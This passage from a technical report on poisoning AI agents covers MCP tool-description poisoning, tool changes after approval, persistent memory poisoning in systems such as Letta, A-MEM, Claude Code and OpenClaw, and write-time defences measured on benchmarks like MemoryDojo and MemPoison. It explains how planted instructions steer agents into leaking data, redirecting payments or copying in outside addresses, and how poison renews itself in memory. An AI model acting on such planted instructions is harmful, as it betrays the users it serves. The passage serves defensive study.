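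The choice of framework made little difference on average. In nine of the twelve setups, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because it rejects a tool whose name is already in use, and 14 of the scenarios reuse a name. AG2's rate was only 4.6%, because its executor rarely completed the outgoing call. Neither framework got its lower rate by checking the tool's description. Smolagents had the highest rate, at 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code, which may get around safety training based on the usual format.

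Even a resistant model can choose a bad tool whose description contains nothing suspicious. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools that web pages offer to browsing agents. Five attacks that relied on a tool's description had average success rates between 0% and 59%. Two attacks that needed only the tool's presence succeeded 94% and 100% of the time.

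The user may not notice a successful attack, because the agent often still completes the requested task. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested older models on 32 poisoning cases in an isolated environment. For command execution, code injection and information leakage, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded at least 98% of the time, and the model still completed at least 99% of the users' own commands.

### What the protocol requires when a tool changes

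MCP lets a server change its tools at any time. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a page of the July 2026 specification, says that a server that supports change notices "SHOULD" send one when its list of tools changes, which is a recommendation and not a requirement. Only clients that have subscribed to the notice receive it, and a malicious server can withhold it.

The page recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls, and that clients show users the inputs before sending them. Neither recommendation makes anyone look at a new description, and the page doesn't require the client to ask for approval again.

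Rashidi tried eight ways of delivering malicious metadata, including one that changed a tool's definition after approval. The protocol did not force renewed approval in any of them. The tests used the older version with the handshake, but the new change notice has the same basic function. It notifies the client that its copy of the list is out of date, so the client can fetch a new one.

The new version also lets clients keep a tool list for a period that the server chooses, which is 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes) in the specification's example. If a client fetches the list at 9:00 and the publisher poisons a description at 9:01, the client can keep using the harmless copy until 9:05. It fetches the poisoned list the next time it needs the list after that.

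This delay protects the agent for a few minutes, but it can also prolong an attack. A client that has already stored the poisoned description may keep using it after the publisher has corrected the original. If a server marks its list as public, a shared gateway may store one copy and give it to many users. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results*, the proposal behind this feature, acknowledges that a malicious server could set a very long period, but rates the risk as minimal because clients can ignore the setting and fetch the list again. That seems right for a client with reason to suspect a problem, but most clients will have no such reason.

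### Which checks catch which kind

| Check | Malicious from the start | Steers another tool | Changed after approval | Honest description, malicious code | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan at installation | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No | Before first use |
| Pinned hash of the metadata | No | Only if added after approval | Yes | No | When the client next fetches the list |
| Renewed approval | No | Only if added after approval | If the reviewer recognises it | No | Before the new version goes live |
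| Allow-list of servers | If the server isn't listed | If the server isn't listed | No | If the server isn't listed | Before connection |
| Runtime inspection | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only if a call or result looks wrong | At each call |

#### Scanning at installation

A scanner checks a tool's metadata for signs of an attack before the agent uses it. Invariant Labs released one, MCP-Scan, ten days after its first disclosure of tool poisoning (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, recommends MCP-Scan for checks before deployment. MCP-Scan also supports pinning and allow-lists, so it can be used for more than a single scan.

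Simple scanners miss many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, which searches descriptions for suspicious patterns, rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. Rashidi's basic filter missed four of eight attacks but raised no false alarms on 25 harmless descriptions.

Those false alarms matter because most tools are presumably harmless. Suppose a company uses 500 tools, and five are poisoned in ways that resemble the test scenarios. At Shaikh and Montaruli's rates, the scanner would catch about two of the five, miss the other three, and reject about 36 harmless tools. Someone would have to read about 38 descriptions to find the two attacks.

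Better pattern lists might help scanners catch poisoned descriptions, but good descriptions often contain instructions too. The useful instruction "Look up the supplier's number before calling this tool" has the same form as a malicious one to read a private file first. A scanner that rejects every instruction would reject many well-written tools.

A single scan at installation can't detect a later change. Scanning again every time the client loads the tool list could, but each scan would still miss the same kinds of attack. No scan of the metadata can find malicious code behind a harmless description.

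#### Pinning a hash

A hash function $H$ turns a text into a short fingerprint, and in practice any change to the text changes the fingerprint. When someone approves a tool definition $d_0$, the client stores $h_0 = H(d_0)$. Each time the client fetches the definition again, it computes $h_t = H(d_t)$ for the fetched version $d_t$ and blocks the tool if $h_t \neq h_0$.

Comparing hashes catches every change to the hashed text, including one in a style new to every scanner. If the client makes the comparison before giving the new definition to the model, the agent never reads the poisoned text. The dwell time is then close to zero, even if the publisher made the change days earlier while the agent was idle.

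The hash has to cover everything the model reads. A client that pins only the main description will miss instructions added to a parameter's description. The client also has to pin the list of tools, because a server could leave every approved tool unchanged and add a new one whose description changes how the model uses the others. The specification recommends that servers return tools in a stable order but doesn't require it, so a client should hash each tool separately to avoid false alarms when only the order has changed.

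Pinning doesn't check whether the first version was safe. If the definition was already poisoned when someone approved it, the client will keep accepting it because it hasn't changed. The client will also block a corrected version until someone approves that too.

The open-source tool mcp-context-protector, from the security company Trail of Bits, works this way. It sits between the host and the server and needs no changes to either. According to the company's page *Model Context Protocol*, the tool records a server's configuration on first use and requires manual approval for any update. It can also scan content and quarantine suspicious responses, which partly makes up for trusting the first version. The page gives no test results, so it is unclear how much the scanning adds.

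Customers can pin a server's code as well as its tool descriptions, but only if they have a copy of the code. Invariant Labs recommends pinning the version of both the server and its tools. If the server runs on the customer's own computers, a hash of the installed package will reveal altered code even when the description is unchanged, though it may miss a change in another component that the package downloads. If the server is remote, the customer has no code to hash, and the publisher can replace the program behind the tool without changing the metadata.

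ETDI, a proposal cited by Shaikh and Montaruli, would add verified identities and digital signatures to tool definitions. A signature would stop an outsider from impersonating a publisher, but in Microsoft's scenario the update comes from a developer on the server itself, who might well be able to sign it.

#### Renewed approval

A changed hash doesn't show whether the publisher corrected a spelling mistake or added an attack, so someone has to review the change. If the tool stays blocked until then, a poisoned description can't affect the agent, but a harmless update can also stop the invoice desk from checking bank details until someone has read it.

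The reviewer needs to see the old and new text side by side, including any normally hidden characters. Rashidi argues that the approval view should match the delivered text byte for byte. In the finance scenario, a second dialog showing the short summary would be useless because the summary hasn't changed.

A reviewer may read a poisoned description and still approve it. The request for thirty invoices looks like part of a fraud check, and the service owner who approved the server without a security review might approve the request too. Microsoft recommends reviewing a changed description as strictly as a change to the agent's own system prompt. This makes sense because the model reads both, but Microsoft gives no evidence on how often reviewers spot the poison. People who approve many harmless updates will probably read each one less carefully.

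It is also unclear who should build this check. Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations in five disclosures, and the organisations rejected all five. Companies that want renewed approval may therefore have to add the check themselves.

#### Allow-lists

An allow-list limits the agent to servers that the organisation has approved. It blocks all other servers before their metadata loads, so it stops their attacks regardless of how they work. But it offers no protection against a server that is already on the list, as the finance scenario shows, and past approval of a publisher is little evidence that a new update is safe.

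Microsoft advises turning off the setting that allows all of a server's tools and enabling only those the agent needs. This blocks newly added tools until someone approves them. It also limits what a poisoned description can do. For example, the description can't make an agent email an attacker if the agent has no tool that sends email.

Allow-lists shouldn't rely on a tool's own risk labels. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but Model Context Protocol (2026) treats these labels as hints that clients must not trust unless they trust the server. If a company lets read-only tools run without confirmation, an attacker has a reason to label a malicious tool read-only.

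#### Runtime inspection

The remaining option is to check what the agent does. A control like the outside detectors that Copilot Studio supports can compare each tool call with the user's request before the client sends it. The model has already read the poisoned description by then, but the call hasn't sent any data.

This suits the attacks that worked best in MCPTox. If the user asks for an email to John and the call contains a different address, the mismatch is visible no matter how persuasive the tool's description was. In the finance scenario, a control could detect that a parameter for a bank check contains thirty invoices. Microsoft suggests blocking sensitive data in outgoing calls and requiring human approval for high-impact actions, but it reports no tests of either measure against this attack.

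The control needs to compare each tool call with what the user asked for and what the tool normally receives. Otherwise, a different recipient or a longer parameter may look ordinary. Users can also miss these changes if the approval dialog hides the parameters, as Cursor's did.

Some detectors examine the model's internal workings instead. Shaikh and Montaruli cite MindGuard, which analyzes the model's attention, roughly which parts of the text influence its next decision. Its reported precision is 94–99%, meaning nearly all of its alarms are correct. Precision doesn't measure how many attacks it misses, and companies that rent a model over the internet can't use the method because they don't have access to the model's internal workings.

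Investigators can also look for suspicious sequences of tool calls afterwards, if someone has logged them. *ChainWatch* (2026), which proposes a detector for multi-step attacks, notes that MCP doesn't require clients to log tool calls. The July 2026 version of MCP recommends logging but still doesn't require it.

Malicious code that uses only the data it is supposed to receive is the hardest for all of these checks to catch. Suppose the bank-check server gets one account number, returns the right answer and sends a copy of the number to someone else. The description is accurate, its hash hasn't changed, and the agent's call is exactly what the analyst wanted. Monitoring the server's network traffic may reveal the extra connection if the server runs on the company's own computers, but the company has nothing to inspect if it runs on the publisher's.

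## How long does poisoned content survive once it is stored?

How long poisoned content survives depends on how many places hold a copy and how often the agent reads them. In the invoice example, the clerk deleted the false bank details on day 31, but the agent prepared another payment to that account on day 35 because a summary from day 20 still contained its number.

### Where the copies are

The original entry often stays because nothing removes it. Some memory systems discard the old entries that the agent has used least recently or least often. Lin and colleagues warn that such rules can keep a malicious entry and drop legitimate ones. For example, a system could keep a false account number because the agent looks it up every week.

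Summaries and extracted facts are stored separately from the message they came from, so they remain after it is deleted. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted secrets in long conversations and had language models write memories from them. A model with 1.5 billion parameters copied the exact secret into a new memory in 14 of 35 cases. With a 7-billion-parameter model, someone with access to all the files could still recover 67 of 71 secrets after the system had securely erased only the original messages. The secrets were private facts, not attacks, but a planted account number would be copied and retained in the same way.

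Deleting the original record does little by itself. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting only the raw record left as much in the summaries as deleting nothing, within statistical error. Because summaries can keep deleted content, *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) treats them as separate objects and tests what a model can recover from them after the source is deleted. *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists cached prompts and procedures that an agent has written for itself as additional places where content can survive.

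New entries can also copy old ones. If the agent pays the paper supplier using the false number, the record of that session will probably mention the number, and the memory system will save the record. Procedures can pass on faults in a similar way. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned new skills from earlier ones, some of them harmful. Removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance, and removing everything derived from them recovered more but not all of it.

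A search index holds its own copy of each passage, usually with a vector (a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning). If someone deletes a poisoned document from a shared folder but nobody updates the index, the agent can keep retrieving the document's passages.

Other leftovers of deleted content can be read only with access to the files, so they are mainly a privacy problem. Some indexes mark a vector as deleted but leave it in the file, and Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, an open-source memory system, writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. These leftovers would become a poisoning problem if someone restored a backup or rebuilt the memory from that table.

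The agent loads instruction files at the start of every session without searching for them, so a poisoned line in one enters its context whatever the user asks.

### One poisoned tool result, five memory systems

MemoryDojo, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, provides the most detailed measurements of survival. It distinguishes persistence from propagation. Persistence means that the agent later retrieves an entry that the memory system wrote or changed in the session when the poison arrived. Propagation means that the agent retrieves poison from an entry that the system wrote or changed in a later session. In the invoice example, retrieving the note from day 0 counts as persistence, and retrieving the summary from day 20 counts as propagation.

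MemoryDojo compares five open-source memory systems, whereas earlier benchmarks, such as MemPoison, mostly kept the memory system fixed. Its 155 trajectories are sequences of ordinary tasks. The agent does each task in a new session, with an empty context but with its memory carried over. The tasks come from four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks come from one setting. Another 31 mix the four settings and run for up to 60 sessions, and the last 31 repeat the mixed tasks after a long history of harmless conversations.

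In the main tests, the researchers add the poison to one tool result in the first session and don't intervene again. The banking poison, for example, tries to make the agent send $10 to a particular account. The researchers then measure three things:

- Insertion is the share of runs in which the memory contains the poison after the first session, whether word for word, reworded or in part.
- Retrieval is the share of later tasks for which the agent's memory supplies some of the poison.
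- Later-task reach is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

For run $j$ with $T_j$ sessions and poison in session $t_{0,j}$, let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's aim in session $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{later-task reach} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_{t>t_{0,j}} z_{j,t}}{\sum_j (T_j - t_{0,j})}.$$

Stored poison can affect a later task only if the agent retrieves it, so the share of later tasks it affects is roughly the retrieval rate multiplied by the share of retrievals that lead to the attacker's action. For A-MEM, that is 89.8% × 23.4% = 21.0%.

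The table gives Yang and colleagues' results for the single-setting trajectories with GPT-5.6-Luna. All columns are for plain payloads except the last, which is for payloads whose wording the researchers optimised for each memory system.

| Memory system | What the agent gets back | Insertion | Retrieval | Later-task reach | Runs with at least one success | Later-task reach, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
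| A-MEM | Linked notes on whole sessions | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | Facts about how things are related | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Letta | A core memory supplied every time, plus search results | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 21.0% |
| Memora | Facts, with the sessions they came from | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 29.8% |

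Four of the five systems stored the poison almost every time, so most of the differences between systems arose after storage. In one banking run, Graphiti kept a word-for-word copy of the poison in its record of the session, but its search returns only short facts about relations, and the facts it returned did not include the poison. In another run, Memora's search found a harmless fact, followed the link to the session behind it, and gave the agent a poisoned record. That record was not among the direct results, so anyone who inspected only those would have missed it.

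Even when the agent retrieved the poisoned content, it usually didn't act on it. About a quarter of retrievals led to the attacker's action in four systems, and 14% did in Mem0. These rates are well below the 60% activation rate in Torres and colleagues' tests, probably because MemoryDojo's users move on to whatever task comes next rather than the one the attacker planned for.

In Letta, the attack succeeded in 15.3% of later tasks and 16.7% of runs, so once it worked in a run, it probably worked in nearly every task that followed. A-MEM's successes were spread over many more runs. The likely reason for the difference is that Letta's agent receives its core memory every time, so poison stored there acts like a poisoned instruction file. Poison stored elsewhere has to rank high enough in a search to be retrieved.

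Optimised payloads raised later-task reach in all five systems, by between 2 and 31 percentage points. With plain payloads, the agent carried out the attacker's aim more often in the first session than in later ones, but optimised payloads reversed this pattern in every system. A team that watched only the session in which an optimised payload arrived would therefore have missed most of the times the agent carried out the attacker's aim.

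The results also depend on the model. Yang and colleagues tested the payloads optimised for GPT-5.6-Luna on three other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta supplied the poison for every later task, and the agent acted on it in 15.1% of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, reach in later tasks was 48.7% for Memora and 0.3% for Graphiti. Graphiti had the lowest reach with all four models.

### How much poison spreads within a memory

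With plain payloads, between 60% and 82% of poisoned retrievals contained only original entries. The other 18% to 40% included at least one later copy, usually alongside the original. With optimised payloads, the share that included a later copy rose to between 37% and 63%.

These shares roughly indicate how much it would help to delete only the original entries. If someone had deleted those entries just before each retrieval, about a fifth to two-fifths of the poisoned retrievals would still have contained poison, and about half with the optimised wording. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries may also make a malicious instruction look like an established rule.

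Poison could spread more in real products than in MemoryDojo, which removes retrieved memories from each session's record before saving it. In MemoryDojo, poison therefore spreads only if it shows up in what the agent does or writes, or if the memory system rewrites an entry on its own. A product that saves the agent's whole context would also save any retrieved poison again.

### Does poison fade?

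In the mixed trajectories of up to 60 sessions, later-task reach fell in four of the five systems (A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora) between the first ten sessions and the period more than 30 sessions after the poisoning. In Letta, it stayed at around 15% throughout, and more than half of the later tasks still retrieved the poison.

The evidence for that trend is limited in later sessions because only six of the 31 mixed trajectories continue for more than 30 sessions after the first. The researchers ran each with four different attacks, which helps, but six sequences of tasks can't show much about what happens after 100 sessions or 1,000.

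In four of the systems, the poison sometimes took effect outside its own setting, though much less often than within it. For example, an instruction about payments could take effect during a travel task. With A-MEM, 27% of retrievals led to the attacker's action when the task came from the poison's own setting, compared with 5% when it came from another.

Next, the researchers filled each memory before the attack with an average of 48 harmless conversations, about 500 messages in all, and ran the same mixed tasks again.

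| Memory system | Retrieval: empty → filled | Later-task reach: empty → filled | Runs with at least one success: empty → filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

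Letta went from the highest later-task reach to none. Yang and colleagues think that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory and how it summarised new material, so the poison was rarely stored permanently. In a separate test that fits this explanation, they put the optimised poison in the middle of a single-setting trajectory instead of in the first session. Letta's later-task reach fell from 46.3% to 6.7%, while Mem0's rose slightly, from 21.0% to 25.0%.

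A new agent with an empty memory may therefore be most vulnerable in its first few sessions. Sunil and colleagues' experiment with six genuine patient records also suggested this. A full memory is unreliable protection, though, because it stopped the attack completely in only one of five systems.

The Memora row also shows how later-task reach can understate the risk. The attack succeeded in 5.32% of later tasks, or about one in 19. But runs had 21 later tasks on average, and 45.16% of runs contained at least one success. Those affected runs averaged two or three successes each. A company whose agent pays suppliers will care more about the share of runs affected than the share of tasks.

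### A warning that came too late

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested complete agents instead of separate memory systems. It ran both OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with models from DeepSeek and Qwen, so the Claude Code results are not results for Anthropic's own models.

In the Persistent Memory Poisoning Attack (PMPA), the user gives the agent a document and asks an ordinary question about it. The document contains a rule for the agent to remember, such as inviting an outside address to every new calendar event. In a new session, the user asks the agent to create a calendar event, and the researchers check whether it invites the outside address. Other versions of the attack cover emails, shared documents and forms.

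| Agent | Rule saved to memory | Rule followed in a new session |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73.7% | 55.5% |
| Claude Code | 66.9% | 81.7% |

The second column appears to describe sessions that start with the rule already in memory. It can't be a share of all attempts, because Claude Code's figure is higher than the share of attempts that saved the rule. Multiplying the two columns suggests that the whole attack succeeds roughly 41% of the time against OpenClaw and 55% against Claude Code. The averages also combine very different results from different models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code followed the stored rule 92.5% of the time, compared with 30.8% for Qwen3-Max in OpenClaw.

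To see whether the rule wears off, the researchers had the agents answer questions about harmless documents between the poisoning and the test. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for this part.

| Task | Claude Code: no harmless tasks in between → five | OpenClaw: no harmless tasks in between → five |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 96.7% → 93.3% | 90.0% → 86.7% |
| Email | 93.3% → 86.7% | 36.7% → 10.0% |
| Shared documents | 83.3% → 76.7% | 73.3% → 63.3% |
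| Form | 86.7% → 50.0% | 83.3% → 66.7% |

All eight attack success rates were lower after five tasks than at the start. Their average fell from 80% to 67%, which is still high enough to be a serious problem. Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent decrease, since the rates sometimes rose after one or three tasks, but that seems too strong. Some of the drops are small enough to be chance, but the overall pattern looks like slow fading, as in most of MemoryDojo's systems.

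The researchers also tested a defence against the calendar attack. In a safety reminder placed before and after the user's request, they told the agent not to save rules from outside sources unless the user confirmed them, and to ask before disclosing information because of a stored rule. When the poison arrived in an image or a PDF, the reminder cut the share of rules saved to between 0% and 7%. It worked less well on plain text, where Claude Code still saved 84% of the rules and OpenClaw 67%.

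Once the rule was in memory, the reminder had almost no effect. Claude Code followed the rule 96.7% of the time with or without the reminder, and OpenClaw's rate went from 97.8% to 96.7% with it. Elsewhere the paper gives OpenClaw's rate without the reminder as 87.8%, which would mean the rate rose when the reminder was added. A stored rule reads like something the user once asked for, which may be why a warning about outside sources no longer seems to apply to it. The test covers only one wording of one reminder, so a stricter control might work better, especially if the software blocked the invitation until the user agreed.

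### Can poison renew itself?

Some memories delete old content automatically. A sliding-window memory, for example, keeps only the most recent text up to a fixed length, so ordinary poison should disappear from it after enough new material is added.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) claim in *Zombie Agents* that an attacker can get around this. (This is a different group from the one behind MemoryDojo.) Their stored instruction tells the agent to return to the attacker's web page before each action, so a new copy of the poison enters the window before the old one drops out. After three exposures, the poison stayed in the window through more than 20 rounds of unrelated tasks, while standard injected instructions disappeared once the window was full.

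The researchers also attacked a retrieval memory with 3,000 entries. After they exposed the agent to the poison 300 times, the database contained about 240 copies of it. When the agent then retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were poisoned, even for unrelated tasks.

Torres and colleagues object that an attack which has to store the same payload hundreds of times isn't realistic, because a memory system with simple deduplication would discard the repeats. This is a fair objection to the retrieval test, which shows little about what happens after one visit to a bad page, but it doesn't apply to the sliding-window test, which needed three exposures. It is also uncertain how much deduplication would help, because the copies in the retrieval test differed in wording. A filter would probably have to compare meanings and not just exact text, and neither group tested one.

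The sliding-window attack works only as long as the agent can reach the attacker's page, so blocking that address should stop the renewal and let the window clear. The repeated visits would also stand out to anyone who checked a log of web requests.

Attacks succeeded much less often when the agent rewrote its memories before saving them. The success rate was about 77% when it stored its raw history, about 12% when it stored reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it stored condensed lessons. Yang, He and colleagues still call such systems fundamentally vulnerable, because a malicious command that survives may become a permanent rule. They are right that 15% is too high for an agent that can run commands on a computer. But the result is more encouraging than their conclusion suggests, because many memory systems already perform this step and it prevented most of the successful attacks. In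 MemoryDojo, Mem0, which extracts facts from a session, similarly lost the plain poison in about two runs out of five.

### MemoryTrap: poison in files that load every time

MemoryTrap is a flaw that Cisco found in Claude Code and reported to Anthropic. The attack began when a user asked the agent to set up a software project from a repository. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user approved. One package ran a malicious script during installation.

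The script changed three things on the user's computer. It overwrote the memory files of every project, not only the one being set up. It altered a global setting so that a hook added the attacker's text to the agent's context before each prompt. It also changed how the agent started, so that automatic memory came back on if the user had turned it off. All three changes were in saved files, so they survived a restart of the computer.

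In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code put the first 200 lines of a memory file into its system prompt, where the model treated them as standing instructions. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and the agent followed it each time. They then planted bad security advice. When asked where to keep a secret API key, the agent recommended writing it directly into the project's source code and gave no warning.

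In version 2.1.50, Anthropic stopped putting user memories in the system prompt. The Cisco researcher who wrote about the case for OWASP calls this the right fix for the path his team had found. The change gave memory files less authority, but someone would still have to find and remove an attacker's hook or changed start-up setting on a computer that was already infected.

Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user, so scripts running under that user's account are allowed to change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This argument has some merit, because a malicious script with those permissions could already have stolen the user's files. But changing the memory files also gave the attacker lasting influence over the agent's advice in projects unrelated to the infected package.

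Cisco's own account of MemoryTrap demonstrates the poison spreading across one user's projects and sessions. People often describe it as spreading between users, but Cisco's account mentions insecure habits reaching teammates only as a risk, and it reports no victims. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco's Idan Habler says a poisoned memory could pass to another user's chat or to a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job.

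Other laboratory work provides better evidence that poisoned content can spread between users. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment with email assistants in which each recipient's agent took in a malicious prompt and sent it to that person's contacts, without anyone clicking anything.

### The tests count sessions, not days

These experiments measure the poison's survival in sessions, tasks or rounds rather than days. If an agent handles $r$ sessions a day, $n$ sessions take $n/r$ days.

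Suppose an invoice agent handles 40 sessions in an eight-hour working day, and a contract-review agent in the same company handles two a week. Counting each task or round as one session gives very different times:

| Laboratory count | Invoice agent | Contract agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmless tasks (PMPA) | 1 hour | 2½ weeks |
| 20 rounds (*Zombie Agents*) | Half a day | 10 weeks |
| 50 earlier sessions (MemoryDojo's filled memories, roughly) | 1¼ days | 25 weeks |
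| 60 sessions (MemoryDojo's longest trajectory) | 1½ days | 30 weeks |

The time before the poisoned content causes harm also differs between the two agents. At Memora's rate of one bad task in 19, the invoice agent would on average make its first bad payment within half a day, while the contract agent might take more than nine weeks to make its first mistake. A monthly check of both memories would come far too late to prevent the bad payment, but quite possibly in time to prevent the contract agent's mistake.

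Nobody in the experiments was trying to find the poison, so these figures show how long it can last if nobody intervenes and are not dwell times. A real case could end much sooner if a supplier complains, or last far longer than 60 sessions.

The effect of automatic expiry also depends on whether the limit is counted in days or sessions. If a company deletes memories after 30 days, the contract agent will run about nine sessions with a poisoned note before it is deleted, and the invoice agent will run nearly 900. If the company keeps only the last 50 sessions, the invoice agent will lose the note in less than two days, and the contract agent will keep it for about six months. Either rule can fail if the poison spreads to new notes, because each copy has a new date.

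## How well do checks catch poisoned data before it is stored?

A write-time check inspects content before it enters the agent's memory or a retrieval store. In the invoice example, it would examine the note "Paper supplier: pay to account ending 4471" on day 0. Blocking the note then would cut the dwell time to almost nothing, and nobody would have to trace copies a month later. But the check must classify the note two weeks before it does any harm, with no information about how the agent will later use it.

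### What each check examines

| Check | What it examines | The false supplier note |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | Wording, compared with a list of suspicious phrases | Contains none of them |
| Perplexity filter | How predictable the wording is | Ordinary English |
| Language model as judge | The meaning of the entry, often with its source and a summary of the memory | Possibly suspicious, because it redirects payments |
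| Consistency check | Conflicts with what the memory already holds | Suspicious if the memory holds the old account |
| Embedding anomaly score | How close the entry's meaning is to users' questions | Suspicious if it is unusually close to them |
| Source label | Where the entry came from | An outside email |
| User confirmation | What the user knows or can find out | Depends on whether the analyst phones the supplier |

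Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so gibberish scores high. Checking it helps catch attacks that rely on strange strings of characters, but web addresses, file paths and settings also score high, and agents have good reasons to save those.

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built a simple consistency check. It compares a new entry $x$ with each trusted memory $m$ and calculates a risk score:

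$$r(x,m)=\min(1,\ 0.45a+0.35s+0.20u)$$

Here $a$ measures how much the wording overlaps, $s$ measures mismatches in details such as email addresses, and $u$ measures the use of words like "update" or "replace". The check blocks the entry if its highest risk score exceeds 0.58. Suppose a supplier announces a new email address, and the resulting note has $a = 0.7$, $s = 1$ and $u = 1$. Its risk score is 0.315 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.865 whether or not the change is genuine, so the check blocks it either way.

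A source label can't show whether the change is genuine either, but later steps can use it to give the note less weight. The software has to add the label itself because the note doesn't name the sender.

Asking the user to confirm a note before it is stored could work if the question is specific enough. In Dash and colleagues' tests, some malicious documents made a user's "yes" count as permission to save a rule. A confirmation request would therefore need to show the exact note and its source. Gao and colleagues tested source labels but not user confirmation.

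### The three levels of poison in MemPoison

The benchmark has 1,227 cases, which Gao and colleagues selected from 12,760 candidates and checked by hand. Each case has some harmless background memories, one or more poisoned messages and a later task. The messages come from a user, a tool or another agent. The cases fall into three levels:

- In 353 cases, a single record is harmful by itself, such as a note that a company's software now lives at an attacker's address.
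- In 253 cases, several records look harmless separately but lead to the wrong conclusion together. One might say that there are two addresses, another that the newer one is faster, and a third might give the newer address.
- In 621 cases, a record acts only in a later context. For example, it might tell the agent to copy an outsider into the month-end financial report.

The researchers ran every task with and without the poison on ten models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini-3 Flash, and with three kinds of memory. The agent received the three most relevant memories for each task. A program compared the words in its answer with the expected correct and poisoned answers. To test this scoring, two people labelled 800 answers. When they agreed that an answer was clearly clean or clearly poisoned, the program's result matched theirs about 98% of the time.

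Without a defence, the poison corrupted 62.55% of answers. GPT-5 had the highest rate, at 66.87%, and the older GPT-4o had the lowest, at 54.67%. The rate was 56.58% for a memory store that split messages into separate facts and 67.91% for one that kept them whole.

The next table gives the share of answers corrupted under each defence. The last column is the share of correct answers when there was no poison.

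| Defence | All cases | One harmful record | Fragments | Later context | Correct without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 94.40% |
| Perplexity filter | 58.64% | 50.49% | 45.18% | 68.75% | 61.28% |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | 52.42% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 93.98% |
| Novelty filter | 43.39% | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 94.02% |
| Input moderation | 30.82% | 14.74% | 31.63% | 39.63% | 93.60% |
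| Perplexity combined with novelty | 30.47% | 20.72% | 28.12% | 36.97% | 93.15% |
| SmoothLLM | 28.13% | 9.24% | 31.35% | 37.55% | 93.20% |
| EraseAndCheck | 27.67% | 10.78% | 30.49% | 36.12% | 93.12% |
| PromptGuard | 27.65% | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% | 93.27% |
| Memory sanitization | 27.27% | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% | 92.98% |
| Consistency check | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 93.71% |
| Model as judge | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 93.81% |
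| Mix | 10.7% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 93.77% |

The novelty filter looks for words and addresses that are not already in the memory. PromptGuard is a classifier for injected instructions. SmoothLLM repeats a safety check on slightly altered copies of the entry, and EraseAndCheck deletes suspicious passages and then checks what is left. Input moderation and memory sanitization follow designs by Sunil and colleagues.

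The mix combines the consistency check, the novelty filter and the lower ranking for less trusted sources. The ranking acts when the agent retrieves memories, so the 10.7% doesn't measure write-time checks alone. By itself, the lower ranking did little against single records but cut corruption from fragments by two-thirds. Fragments need to reach the agent together, so pushing one out of the top three can stop the attack.

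The plain perplexity filter was worse than no filter against single harmful records. It also reduced correct answers to 61.28% when there was no poison, probably because it removed true but unusual-looking entries that the agent needed.

### Why the second and third levels get through

A check that judges one entry at a time can only find problems within that entry. An attacker can split a false conclusion across several entries so that none of them contains it, or store a record that does harm only during a later task. Catching either attack before storage would require predicting which other entries will arrive or what the user will ask.

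Gao and colleagues traced where the attacks stopped, averaging over the write-time defences. For single harmful records, the checks kept the poison out of memory in 40.19% of cases. Fragments were most often stopped at the search, which failed to retrieve the complete set in 38.59% of cases after the memory had stored it. Corruption at this level rose sharply when the researchers raised the number of memories retrieved at a time above three, which would give the search a better chance of finding every fragment. For the third level, the agent stored the poison, retrieved it and moved towards the attacker's answer in 47.16% of cases.

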